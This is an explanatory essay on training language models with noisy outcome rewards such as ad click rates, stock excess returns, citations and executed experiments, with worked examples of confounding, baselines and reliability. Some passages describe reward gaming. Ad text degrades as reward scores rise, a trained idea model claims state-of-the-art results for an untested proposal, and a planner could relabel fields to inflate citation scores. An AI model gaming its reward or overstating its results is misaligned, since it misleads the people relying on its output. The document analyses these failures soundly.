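Meta's advertising software includes a tool that suggests ad text. An advertiser types a first version, a language model writes variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained a model for this tool, AdLlama, using the click-through rates of past ads (the share of views that led to a click). They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. Purchases are closer to what advertisers want, but they are so rare that purchase data would have been much noisier.

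An ad's click rate depends on its image, its audience and what it sells, as well as its wording. To isolate the wording, the team used data from an older feature that let advertisers enter several texts for one ad, all written by people. These texts shared the same image, title and targeting, so subtracting one click rate from another removes whatever those contributed:

(q + τ₁ + e₁) − (q + τ₂ + e₂) = (τ₁ − τ₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

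Here q is the part of the click rate that doesn't come from the wording, τ₁ and τ₂ are the effects of the two texts, and e₁ and e₂ are random noise.

The team collected about 7 million pairs, in which each text had at least 2,000 views. They then trained a reward model, which gives each text a score r, to predict the winner of each pair:

P(text 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly. They say it was worse at ranking similar texts but give no accuracy figure. It probably did worse because click rates differ greatly between industries. If restaurant ads got clicks on 5 percent of views and real-estate ads on 1 percent, a model could predict click rates well just by recognizing the industry, without learning which wording works.

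The team then used reinforcement learning to train Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2, to write text that would score highly. They subtracted a penalty for straying far from the starting model and another for length, because the model tended to write too much. As training continued, the scores kept rising, but the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so the team used a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version.

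### How 57 percent accuracy can be enough

The reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57 percent of pairs that were not in its training data, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the click counts. Suppose one text has a true click rate of 3.2 percent, the other has 3.0 percent, and each gets 2,000 views. Random variation gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 0.54 percentage points, so the better text has the higher measured rate only about 64 percent of the time. A reward model that always picked the better text would score only about 64 percent on such pairs.

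A weak signal can also become clear over many comparisons. Suppose texts that open with a question do better than otherwise similar texts 57 percent of the time. In 100 independent pairs, they have about a 90 percent chance of doing better in the majority, and in 1,000 pairs they almost certainly will. With 7 million pairs, a model can learn many such patterns and combine them when it scores a new text.

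This works only for errors unrelated to the wording. If the reward model consistently overrates long texts, more training will produce longer texts, so the team needed the length penalty.

### The ten-week test

Between February and April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or an earlier model. The earlier model started from the same version of Llama and had learned to imitate well-written ads, but it had never learned from click rates.

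Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The 6.7 percent estimate uses each advertiser's earlier click rate as a control variate, and also adjusts for other characteristics such as industry and budget. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04 and 3.44 percent, a gain of 13 percent. The adjustment halved the estimated gain and cut its standard error by about a third.

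Some of the gain may have come from the number of ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more variations, and Meta's software shows the best-performing ones more often, so having more to choose from could raise the click rate by itself. The researchers did not report whether the extra clicks led to purchases.

The test compared AdLlama with a model that wasn't trained on click data, not with one trained on raw click rates, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using pairs.

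### What ad delivery may leave behind

Two texts with the same targeting may still reach different people. The older feature automatically tested texts and shifted views towards the ones that performed best, so it didn't assign views at random. Suppose some users click on 5 percent of ads and others on 1 percent, whatever the wording. If frequent clickers account for 60 percent of one text's views and 40 percent of the other's, residual confounding will produce click rates of 3.4 and 2.6 percent even though the texts are equally good. The minimum of 2,000 views could also distort the data by excluding texts that the software dropped early.

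Confounding in the training data can't explain the result of the ten-week test, because the researchers assigned advertisers at random, but it may have made AdLlama worse than it could have been. The test is also weakened by competition between the two groups of advertisers for the same users. If AdLlama's ads drew clicks away from the other group's ads, the measured gain would exceed the benefit to advertisers as a whole, just as a grocery plan looks better than it is if it takes shoppers from a comparison region.

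### Scoring an ad against a human-written one

Alibaba's researchers avoided the delivery problem by showing competing texts to users with equal probability. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a model to write titles for items on a shopping platform. Every item already had a title written by a person, so they set out to maximize

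click rate of the generated title − click rate of the human title

The human title's click rate is a baseline that doesn't depend on what the model writes, and subtracting it removes the differences between popular and unpopular items.

The researchers' first attempt failed. They tested several generated titles for each item and kept the ones that beat the human title. They then trained a model on 50,000 of these winning pairs using direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. The trained model's titles beat the human titles only 42.1 percent of the time.

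Chen and colleagues blame noise, because most items had few views. Models trained on items with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3 percent of test pairs, compared with 54.9 percent for models trained on items with 100 to 500 views and 57.6 percent for those trained on items with more than 500. Keeping only the winning titles makes this noise more harmful. If five generated titles and the human title are all equally good, at least one generated title will beat the human title by luck for five items in six.

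For the second attempt, they generated better candidates by having a model imitate successful titles, and collected 500,000 pairs. They also ran every comparison on two separate groups of users. A pair got full weight if the generated title won in both groups and half weight otherwise. This filter is mild because a title that won the first comparison by luck has a 50% chance of winning the second. They also gave more weight to pairs with a larger gain in click rate.

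They tested each version for two weeks on a million items that they had not used in training.

| How the model learned to write titles | Generated title beat the human title | Change in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no extra training | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Copying the best winner for each item | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| Pairs, all with equal weight | 56.0% | +3.5% |
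| Pairs weighted by whether the win was repeated | 58.5% | +3.8% |
| Pairs weighted by repetition and size of gain | 60.2% | +4.8% |

The last three rows use the same outcomes and training method, so they are fairly direct evidence that handling noise carefully improves the trained model. The gain was smaller in full use across the platform, where the generated titles raised the click rate by 1.11 percent and revenue per thousand views by 1.02 percent. The revenue figure matters more, since a title can attract clicks without leading to sales.

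### Trading-R1 and the excess return

A stock bought during a boom usually makes money, even if it was a poor choice. The obvious remedy is to subtract the market's return, on the same logic as paying chief executives for beating their competitors.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a language model to read news, company accounts and price data, write an investment case, and end with one of five recommendations from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Their first version, Trading-R0, learned from the excess return x, which is the stock's return minus the market's return over the same period. A recommendation in the right direction earned

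b × (1 − | |s| − I | / 2) × min(1, |x|/u) − κ

where b is the maximum reward and κ is a trading cost. The strength of the recommendation, |s|, is 1 for an ordinary buy or sell and 2 for a strong one, and I is the strength that the excess return justified. The reward stops growing once the excess return reaches u.

Suppose b is 1, u is 5 percent, κ is 0.05, and an excess return between 1 and 3 percent justifies a "buy." If a stock gains 8 percent while the market gains 6 percent, the excess return is 2 percent, so "buy" earns 0.35 and "strong buy" earns 0.15. A recommendation in the wrong direction loses points, and "hold" gains points only if the excess return is close to zero.

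This formula correctly applies the cap after subtracting the market's return, but it subtracts the same return from every stock, even though some stocks are more exposed to the market than others. If a stock usually moves twice as far as the market and the market rises 6 percent, the stock's excess return will be about 6 percent, and any model that recommended it will seem skillful.

Trading-R0's rewards repeatedly rose and collapsed during training. Xiao and colleagues blame this on combining the market reward with a reward for formatting, so the failure is not evidence against using excess returns.

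For the final version, Trading-R1, the researchers calculated each stock's returns over 3, 7 and 15 days without subtracting the market's return. They divided these returns by their recent volatility and combined them into one number. They labeled the top 15 percent of these numbers "strong buy", the next 32 percent "buy", and so on down to the lowest 3 percent. The model received the highest reward for matching the label. Dividing by volatility makes calm and turbulent periods comparable, but it leaves the market's direction in the label, so most stocks get buy labels during a general rally. The paper describes the stock returns as future returns, but the published algorithm, taken literally, computes returns over the preceding days.

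Xiao and colleagues tested the model on prices from June to August 2024. It earned 8.1 percent on Nvidia, 5.8 percent on Apple and 3.3 percent on a fund that tracks the American market, and it beat GPT-4.1 on five of the six stocks and funds reported. This is weak evidence of skill. The test covered only three months, and the researchers compared the model with other language models but not with holding the stocks. They excluded the test months from training but trained on the months before and after. The roughly 100,000 training examples came from only 14 stocks and funds over 354 trading days, or about 5,000 distinct cases, many with overlapping returns.

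Weak tests are common in this field. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems in which language models trade. Only 50 reported keeping training and test data in time order, and only 47 stated their trading costs.

### The alpha reward

Three researchers at Concordia University in Montreal made the clearest case for subtracting the market. In *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Neagu, Khan and Kosseim, 2026), they describe an entry for a competition in which a program decides each day whether to be long, flat or short in Bitcoin and in Tesla shares. A long position gains when the price rises, a flat position holds nothing, and a short position gains when the price falls. Their "alpha reward" for day t is

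rₜ = log(Vₜ/Vₜ₋₁) − log(cₜ/cₜ₋₁)

where V is the value of the program's portfolio and c is the price of the asset. Buying and holding earns exactly zero every day. Added up over a whole period, the daily rewards equal the logarithm of the portfolio's growth divided by the asset's growth. If the portfolio grows by 10 percent while Tesla grows by 25 percent, the total is log(1.10/1.25) = −0.13, even though the program made money.

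Neagu and colleagues argue that this subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the program's trades do not move prices. Their argument applies the earlier proof about baselines to trading. It would fail for a fund large enough to push up the price of what it buys, because the fund's purchases would then raise the return being subtracted.

They also claim that the subtraction reduces variance, which is true for a long position but not for the other two. Here m is the asset's daily log return, σ² is its variance, and trading costs are ignored.

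| Position | Raw reward | Variance | Alpha reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | m | σ² | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | −m | σ² |
| Short | about −m | about σ² | about −2m | about 4σ² |

When a program is flat, it has no exposure to the price, so subtracting the asset's return only adds noise to its reward. When it is short, the subtraction quadruples the variance. If a program splits its days equally among long, flat and short positions without regard to price movements, the alpha reward has about 2.5 times the variance of the raw reward.

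If a long position counts as 1, flat as 0 and short as −1, subtracting the asset's return reduces variance only if the average position is above one half. This follows from the earlier rule for control variates, because the best coefficient is roughly the average position and the alpha reward always uses a coefficient of 1. A developer could instead subtract the asset's return times the average position from earlier training, which doesn't depend on the current decision.

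### Results in a rising and a falling market

Neagu and colleagues trained four standard reinforcement learning algorithms on prices up to the end of 2022. For validation, they chose the version of each model that had the best results on prices from January 2023 to August 1, 2024. They then tested the chosen models on prices from August 2025 to April 2026. The table shows total returns.

| | Tesla: validation | Tesla: test | Bitcoin: validation | Bitcoin: test |
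|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 106% | 16.5% | 289% | −34.3% |
| Policy gradient | 102% | 14.0% | 109% | −14.5% |
| PPO | 170% | 2.5% | 190% | −33.8% |
| Deep Q-learning | 830% | 52.6% | 277% | −23.2% |
| DDPG | 262% | 55.0% | 260% | 1.6% |

Validation results were a poor guide to test results. Deep Q-learning gained 830 percent on Tesla in validation but 53 percent in the test. It also had the best validation score on Bitcoin, measured by return relative to volatility, but lost 23 percent in the test. The researchers had chosen it for the live competition because of its validation scores, and they kept it after seeing that DDPG did better in the test.

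They attribute much of the gap to the market, because both assets rose strongly during validation, while Bitcoin fell during the test. Their selection method made this worse. They used the alpha reward only in training and chose among the trained models by whole-portfolio performance, including the market's gains. In a rising market this favors models that stay long, so selection reintroduced the effect of market luck that they had removed from training. The competition judged entries on unadjusted returns, which explains the choice, but a developer who adjusts outcomes for training should also adjust them when selecting a model.

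The test results are less impressive than they look. All four models beat buying and holding Bitcoin, but a program that never traded would have too, and only DDPG beat that program. On Tesla, DDPG finished 38 percentage points ahead of buying and holding. Luck could explain a lead of that size, because daily price changes of about 2.2 percent add up to a standard deviation of about 35 percent over 256 days. The test also left out trading costs.

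Neagu and colleagues did not report training the same models on the raw reward, so their results can't show whether subtracting the market's return helped.

### Why a strategic plan is harder to learn from

The advertising models learned from hundreds of thousands or millions of comparisons. Alibaba's results took only two weeks to collect, and each comparison was between two texts for the same item. The trading models also got quick results, but they had only a few thousand days of prices, and the market could change completely between training and use.

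Other product decisions have slower feedback. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping app, that proposes changes to how the app recommends products. The company tests each change on some of its users, and a language model reads the results and proposes the next one. Because such tests are slow and expensive, the researchers consider ordinary reinforcement learning impractical here. They leave the language model's weights unchanged and store the lessons of each test in a searchable record. The system scores a change by

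U = Σⱼ wⱼρⱼΔyⱼ − λ Σₖ wₖ max(0, −ρₖΔyₖ)

where Δy is the measured change in a metric compared with a control group, ρ is the confidence in that measurement (from 0 to 1), and w is the metric's importance. The first sum covers the metrics the company wants to improve. The second penalizes declines in metrics it wants to protect, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A 4 percent rise measured with a confidence of 0.5 counts as 2 percent, which stops the system from chasing lucky results. The same discount applies to declines, so a real but uncertain loss in a protected metric may get too little attention. In live use, the system raised sales through the app's shopping cart by 4.8 percent.

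A grocery chain's restocking plans fall between these product tests and a one-off strategic decision. Suppose the chain compares two plans in five pairs of regions every quarter, and each region gives one independent result. If one plan earns $2,000 more per region on average, and luck moves each region's profit with a standard deviation of $15,000, the chain needs about 185 pairs, or more than nine years, for a 90 percent chance that the better plan shows the higher average profit. If adjusting for outside shocks cuts the standard deviation to $6,000, it needs about 30 pairs, or 18 months.

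By contrast, the chain decides only once to open stores in another country, and it waits years for the result. No other company is identical except for having stayed at home. A comparison with other companies that expanded abroad would also reflect differences in products, finances and timing, some of which influenced the decision to expand.

A developer could break the expansion into smaller, recurring decisions, such as how to price each product or how much stock to send to a new store. These decisions can be compared with closely similar cases and can produce results quickly, but the whole plan may still fail. In the simulated wholesale business described earlier, rewarding individual restocking decisions raised the rewards but lowered profit over the quarter.

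## How can research outcomes be adjusted?

Research outcomes are harder to adjust than sales because most projects have no similar project to compare them with. A grocery chain sells the same goods in every region every week, but a laboratory may finish three projects a year, each on a different question. Synthetic control also doesn't work for a new paper, because it requires outcome data from before the plan began, which a new paper doesn't have.

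Research results also arrive late and are very unequal. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication. Only 5 percent of the scientists they studied had written a paper with 200 or more. A planner trained on raw citation counts would learn mostly from a few papers.

A good plan can produce a null result. Suppose a $2 million trial has a 20 percent chance of finding a drug worth $50 million. The plan is worth $8 million on average, but four times in five it loses $2 million. Averaging over many trials would reveal its value, but few laboratories run that many. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014) notes that some scholars take the randomness of discovery as a reason not to measure impact at all.

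### Shocks to a research project

The earlier rule for shocks was to subtract the effect the shock would have had under the alternative plan. A research plan usually can't change the shock, but it can change how exposed the project is to it.

| Shock | How the plan changes its effect |
|---|---|
| A rival publishes first | A faster or more unusual project loses less |
| A funder cuts its budget | A cheaper project loses less |
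| Interest in a field surges | A project on that topic gains more |
| Someone releases a new tool or dataset | A project that can use it gains more |

Few laboratories could say how each shock would have affected a project they never ran, so in practice analysts compare a finished project with other people's projects.

### Citations relative to field and year

The usual adjustment divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 60 citations where the average is 40 scores 60/40 = 1.5. A paper with 30 citations where the average is 10 scores 30/10 = 3, so it ranks higher with half as many citations. Subtracting the average would give both papers 20. Analysts usually divide because 20 extra citations are more unusual in a field that averages 10 than in one that averages 40. *BIP! Ranker* (2026) gives biology and mathematics as an example of fields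 with raw counts that are hard to compare.

One highly cited paper can distort the average. If 99 papers average 10 citations and one has 1,000, the average for all 100 is about 20, and a paper with 30 citations falls from 3 times the average to 1.5 times. Percentiles avoid this problem. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) ranks papers within their topic and year, but warns that ranking this way doesn't remove differences between authors, institutions and projects.

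Papers also need equal time to collect citations. *MIRAI* (2026) counts only the citations from a paper's first n years, Cₙ, and uses ln(1 + Cₙ) to limit the influence of very large counts. It does not adjust for field because the available labels were too coarse, especially for interdisciplinary work. Instead, the model infers the field from the title and abstract. That is reasonable for predicting citations, but a reward based on those predictions would favor popular fields.

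Dividing by the field average creates a different problem if the planner chooses the field. A paper that would get 30 citations under either label scores 3 in a field averaging 10 and 0.75 in a field averaging 40, so the planner can gain by relabeling its work. The planner also gets no credit for moving into an important field before others do. A developer can prevent the relabeling by assigning the field before the planner starts, but then the planner can't earn credit for choosing a better one.

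### The team's share of the result

Field averages ignore who did the work. Sinatra and colleagues model the citations c that a paper receives in ten years as

c = Q × p

where Q is a factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is the potential of the particular project, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. The model grew out of a surprising pattern: a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of that scientist's papers. Luck alone could produce this pattern, but a model with only luck got other facts wrong, such as how the citations of a scientist's best paper rise with the number of papers. Adding Q fixed this.

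On a logarithmic scale, Q has a variance of 0.21 and p has a variance of 0.93, and the two are uncorrelated. Q therefore accounts for 0.21/1.14, or about 18 percent, of the variation between papers. Increasing Q by one standard deviation multiplies citations by about 1.6, while increasing p by one standard deviation multiplies them by about 2.6.

Sinatra and colleagues call p luck, but it covers everything that differs between one scientist's papers, including the quality of the plan. A developer who wants to score plans should therefore remove Q, which reflects the skill and reputation of the people who carried out the plans. Suppose the team behind the 30-citation paper usually gets three times its field's average, and the team behind the 60-citation paper usually gets 0.75 times its field's. Dividing each paper's score by its team's usual score changes the scores from 3 and 1.5 to 1 and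 2, which reverses the ranking again.

Correcting for Q requires a long publication record. If an analyst estimates Q from n earlier papers, the estimate has an error variance of 0.93/n on the logarithmic scale. With four or fewer papers, this error adds more variance than the 0.21 the correction removes. Even with ten, the total variance falls only from 1.14 to about 1.02. The better reason to correct for Q is confounding, since strong teams may get the more ambitious plans.

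The model is also disputed. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the same facts could arise without differences in talent if scientists cite papers at random and copy references from one another. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model to allow for periods of unusually high impact. If such periods occur, a career average is a poor guide to a team's current work. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extends the model to other creative fields and warns that one big hit may reflect a lucky p rather than a high Q.

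### Projects just above and below a funding line

Unmeasured differences between teams matter less if chance decides who gets the money. Reviewers can't reliably separate proposals of nearly equal quality, so those just above a funding line should resemble those just below it. The estimated effect of funding is then

effect = average outcome just above the line − average outcome just below it

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* applies this idea to 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who won an early-career grant, 26 percent won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who were turned down. Most programs had no exact cutoff, so the researchers estimated one and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. In this comparison, 20 percent of funded applicants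 and 18 percent of unfunded applicants won a later grant. Most of the original gap therefore reflected differences between the applicants. The researchers estimated about a 9 percent chance that the smaller gap was not a real advantage.

Winning a grant narrowly made no clear difference to citations, adjusted for field and year. But among people who applied again, those who had narrowly lost were cited more between the two applications than those who had narrowly won. The researchers favored a simple explanation, that rejected applicants were more likely to try again if their work was going well, over the idea that early rejection makes scientists stronger. A developer who scores only projects that reach publication could be misled in a similar way, because weak projects may drop out more often under some plans than others.

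This method helps set rewards mainly by estimating how much a funding cut hurts a typical project near the funding cutoff. It gives an average for many projects instead of a score for one, and it provides little evidence about outstanding proposals far above the cutoff. It is also unclear what would have happened without the funding, because a rejected team may do the same project with someone else's money.

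### Learning from pairs of papers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on pairs of papers from the same field and period, much as Meta paired ads that differed only in text. They started with 2.1 million papers and matched each paper with another from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts satisfied

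c_high − c_low ≥ 8 and (c_high − c_low)/c_high ≥ 0.3

This left 720,341 pairs of papers, 83 percent of them in physics. The model, Scientific Judge, takes both papers' titles, abstracts and dates and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

The larger of the two main versions picked correctly in 82.7 percent of test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 81.6 percent. An answer counted only if the model gave the same one when the order of the papers was swapped. The test included only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least 50 percent, so the results show little about how well the model judges closer pairs. Accuracy also rose from 69.6 to 81.4 percent on papers published after the original model's release, so memory of the papers doesn't explain the improvement. In biology,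 which was not in the training data, accuracy rose only from 65.0 to 70.6 percent.

Matching by category and date removes broad differences between fields and the advantage of older papers. It doesn't remove the effects of the authors' fame, their institution's prestige or a surge of interest in one topic within a category. Scientific Judge isn't given the authors' names, but fame still affects the citation counts it learns from. If famous groups favor certain topics or methods, it can learn to prefer those topics and methods.

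Tong and colleagues tested for this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and with 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so Scientific Judge has learned more than which authors and topics are popular. But the pairs were matched by author only in this test, not in training. Two papers by the same professor can also have different coauthors, one much better known than the other.

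*LLM4Impact* (2026) suggests another way to handle fame. Its model predicts citations from information that includes a paper's authors, institutions and venue, and users can change one of these while keeping the rest fixed. A developer could therefore score every plan as if the same team had written it. This would work only if the model had correctly separated the effect of the team from that of the idea, which is the same confounding problem.

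### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. Scientific Judge compared each proposal with the others written for the same paper, and the reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three leading language models preferred the trained model's idea to the original model's for 81.5 percent of papers. When the researchers instead used a judge with no citation training, the figure was 73.0 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on citations.

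The instructions allowed Scientific Thinker to move to another field, but the judge was trained only on pairs from the same field and was asked only which idea would get more citations. Nothing in this setup stops Scientific Thinker from drifting towards crowded fields.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that the papers in Tong and colleagues' pairs pursue different goals, so a judge may learn which topics are popular. Their reward model rates an idea for a stated research goal on five levels based on citations per year, without adjusting for field. If the two example papers were four years old, the one with 60 citations would rate "high" and the one with 30 "medium", the opposite of the field-adjusted order. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review papers, also doesn't adjust for field. It divides citations by five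 and caps the result at 10, so the paper with 60 citations would have a target of 10 and the one with 30 a target of 6.

Kale and colleagues partly correct this by training with a version of GRPO that compares four ideas for the same goal. This largely cancels out the effect of the goal's popularity, but not that of a method's popularity, because the four ideas can use different methods.

The share of ideas judged impactful by a majority of three language models rose from 31 to 52 percent after training. Individually, the models' figures after training ranged from 20 percent for the strictest to 82 percent for the most lenient. In one published example, the trained model wrote that its method achieves state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, though the method was only a proposal. Rewarding ideas for how they read can encourage such claims, and adjusting citations better would not prevent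 them.

### Repeated runs of an experiment

In computational research, a team can rerun an experiment with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts a result from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) in which ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, looked like results from two different algorithms. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the same training update scored anywhere from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds, and a claim that an earlier draft had based on a single run did not hold up.

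Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a new method is truly better by 2 points. With three runs of each method, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is larger than the effect. A 90 percent chance that the better method has the higher average requires eight runs of each. *SERA* (2026), which tested coding agents in 78 conditions, also recommends skepticism about gains below 2 to 3 percent when there are only three seeds.

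Picking the best of many single runs makes this worse. If a planner tries ten equally good ideas once each, the top scorer will appear about 4.6 points better than it is. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent that guards against this by measuring how much results vary between seeds. The agent then reruns its best result with new seeds and accepts the gain only if it is at least twice that variation.

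A team that varies only a model's random starting weights will underestimate how much luck affects its results, and so will be too confident in them. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that starting weights contributed much less variation than the choice of which data to train on and which to test on.

A developer also should not always prefer stable results. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran an AI research agent four times on each of six scientific problems. Gains from better engineering were stable across runs, and a large gain from a stronger underlying model appeared in every run. Gains from new scientific insights varied more. A reward that penalizes variation would therefore push a planner towards routine engineering.

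### Rewards from executed experiments

Researchers can carry out ideas instead of guessing how good they are. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a proposed idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the result. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and another was to train a small language model faster. All ideas for a task started from the same code and had the same data and time limit, so differences in resources and topic could not affect the comparison.

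The researchers used the results as rewards for a model that proposed ideas. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not steadily improve. On the other task, the model increasingly proposed the same two simple changes, which made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. These are serious weaknesses in research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than many adequate ones.

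This probably happened partly because ideas earned zero when their code failed. Suppose an ambitious idea reaches 65 percent accuracy when its code runs, but the coding system can make it run only 30 percent of the time. A simple idea reaches 49 percent and runs 95 percent of the time. Their average rewards are 0.195 and 0.466. The reward therefore depends on the coding system's limits as well as the idea's quality. Complex ideas fail more often, so running more experiments won't remove the error. A developer could give failed ideas to a better coding system before scoring them.

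A search that kept the best ideas and built on them did better, without changing the model's weights. It raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the best student's 68.8 percent. On the other task it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also work in larger models or on other data.

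When experiments cost too much to run for every idea, a model can predict which of two ideas will do better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) both train models on pairs of ideas with the same goal and known benchmark results. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) proposes using such predictors as rewards. But if the training pairs come from published papers, they will include few of the ideas that failed.

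### Value that no adjustment recovers

Citations don't show whether a discovery would have happened anyway. Suppose a paper gets 500 citations, but a rival would have published the same result six months later. The plan behind the paper brought the result forward by six months, which could be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Comparing the paper's citations with those of other papers from its field and year doesn't solve this problem, because those papers don't show when the result would otherwise have been published.

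A null result can save other laboratories years of work on a dead end, but the data don't record that benefit if nobody publishes or cites the result. The data also omit the benefits of a method that doctors or engineers use without writing papers. Kale and colleagues list reproducibility, software use, clinical relevance and benefits to society among the things their reward does not measure. Some important papers also attract little attention for years, so a planner trained on early citations would learn to avoid similar work.

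Experts' judgments of research often differ from citation counts. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (Sajindra and Ó Colgáin, 2026) studied researchers in Ireland who had written more than one paper in the top tenth of their field by citations in a single year. These researchers tended to keep producing such papers. But the median winner of a peer-reviewed grant had written either no such papers or fewer than the median researcher in the citation ranking. Citation data can't show whether the reviewers valued something that citations miss or chose badly.

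Experts also disagree. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum researchers to compare pairs of proposals and found that some had opposite preferences about the same pair. Their system uses evidence that appeared after a proposal to correct the rubric for judging new ones, for instance by requiring better support for claims of novelty. It rejects corrections that depend on information nobody had at the time. Later evidence can thus improve a process score, but it can't show whether a new concept matters more than a widely useful tool. Someone has to decide that before any outcome can count as a success.

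## How much noise and systematic error can training absorb?

Adjusted outcomes always contain some error, whether they come from a grocery region or a laboratory. A planner's chance of learning from them depends on how large the error is compared with the real differences between plans, and on how many outcomes the developer has. Reliability combines these in one number, the share of the variance in a reward component that comes from real differences between plans:

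reliability = s² / (s² + b² + σ²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of true plan effects, b is the standard deviation of residual confounding across kinds of plan, σ is the standard deviation of random noise in one outcome, and n is the number of independent outcomes averaged for each kind of plan. The formula assumes that the true effects, the confounding and the noise are unrelated to one another.

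In the grocery example, s is 2 (in thousands of dollars a week). Raw profit has a σ of 15, and good control variates cut this to 6.

| Outcomes averaged per kind of plan | Raw | Adjusted | Adjusted, with confounding (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 57 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Adjustment cuts the number of outcomes needed for a reliability of 0.5 from 57 to 9. But if confounding varies as much as the true effects do, no amount of data can raise reliability above 0.5. In Facebook's advertising data, the errors were often larger than the true effects, so confounding can easily vary more than the true effects do.

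Reliability also shows how much to trust a surprising result. Assuming bell-shaped data, if a plan's adjusted outcome is $10,000 above average, the best guess is that the plan itself is $1,000 better than average, compared with about $175 if the outcome is raw.

A company may carry out each plan only once, but plans share features, and n can count every plan with the same feature. For example, hundreds of different plans might include ordering extra salads before a hot weekend. Reliability can fall during training because a planner tends to propose plans that are more alike as it improves. If s shrinks to 1, it takes 36 adjusted outcomes to reach a reliability of 0.5.

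### Ten regions can count as one and a half

The n in the formula counts only independent outcomes. Suppose ten regions try the same kind of plan in the same week, and the analyst makes no adjustment. As before, the common shock has a standard deviation of $12,000 and regional luck has one of $9,000. Averaging shrinks the regional luck but not the common shock, so the average of the ten still has a standard deviation of about $12,300. In general, n outcomes with a correlation of ρ are worth

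n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is 144/225 = 0.64, so the ten regions count as about 1.5 outcomes. A thousand regions would count as fewer than 1.6.

Adjusted outcomes can have the same problem, because regions still share any part of the shock that the baseline misses. If a quarter of the remaining variance is common to all regions, nine adjusted outcomes from one week are only as informative as three independent ones, and reliability falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The chain can avoid this by running rival plans in the same week and comparing their outcomes, since a shock that adds the same amount to both cancels out.

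### How confounding trains the wrong habit

Noise slows learning, but a planner can learn something false from residual confounding. In the earlier example, approving bold plans mostly in booms made them look $5,000 a week better than they were. If cautious plans are actually $2,000 a week better, bold plans will appear $3,000 a week better. With a standard deviation of $6,000 per adjusted outcome, bold plans will have the higher average 64 percent of the time after one outcome from each type of plan, 87 percent after ten from each, and more than 99.9 percent after a hundred from each.

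The average update therefore makes bold plans more likely. The planner then proposes more bold plans, managers approve them in the next boom, and the new outcomes contain the same error.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the same problem in policies trained on records of past decisions that omit a confounding factor. According to *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), an analyst cannot determine from such records how well a new policy would perform without making further assumptions.

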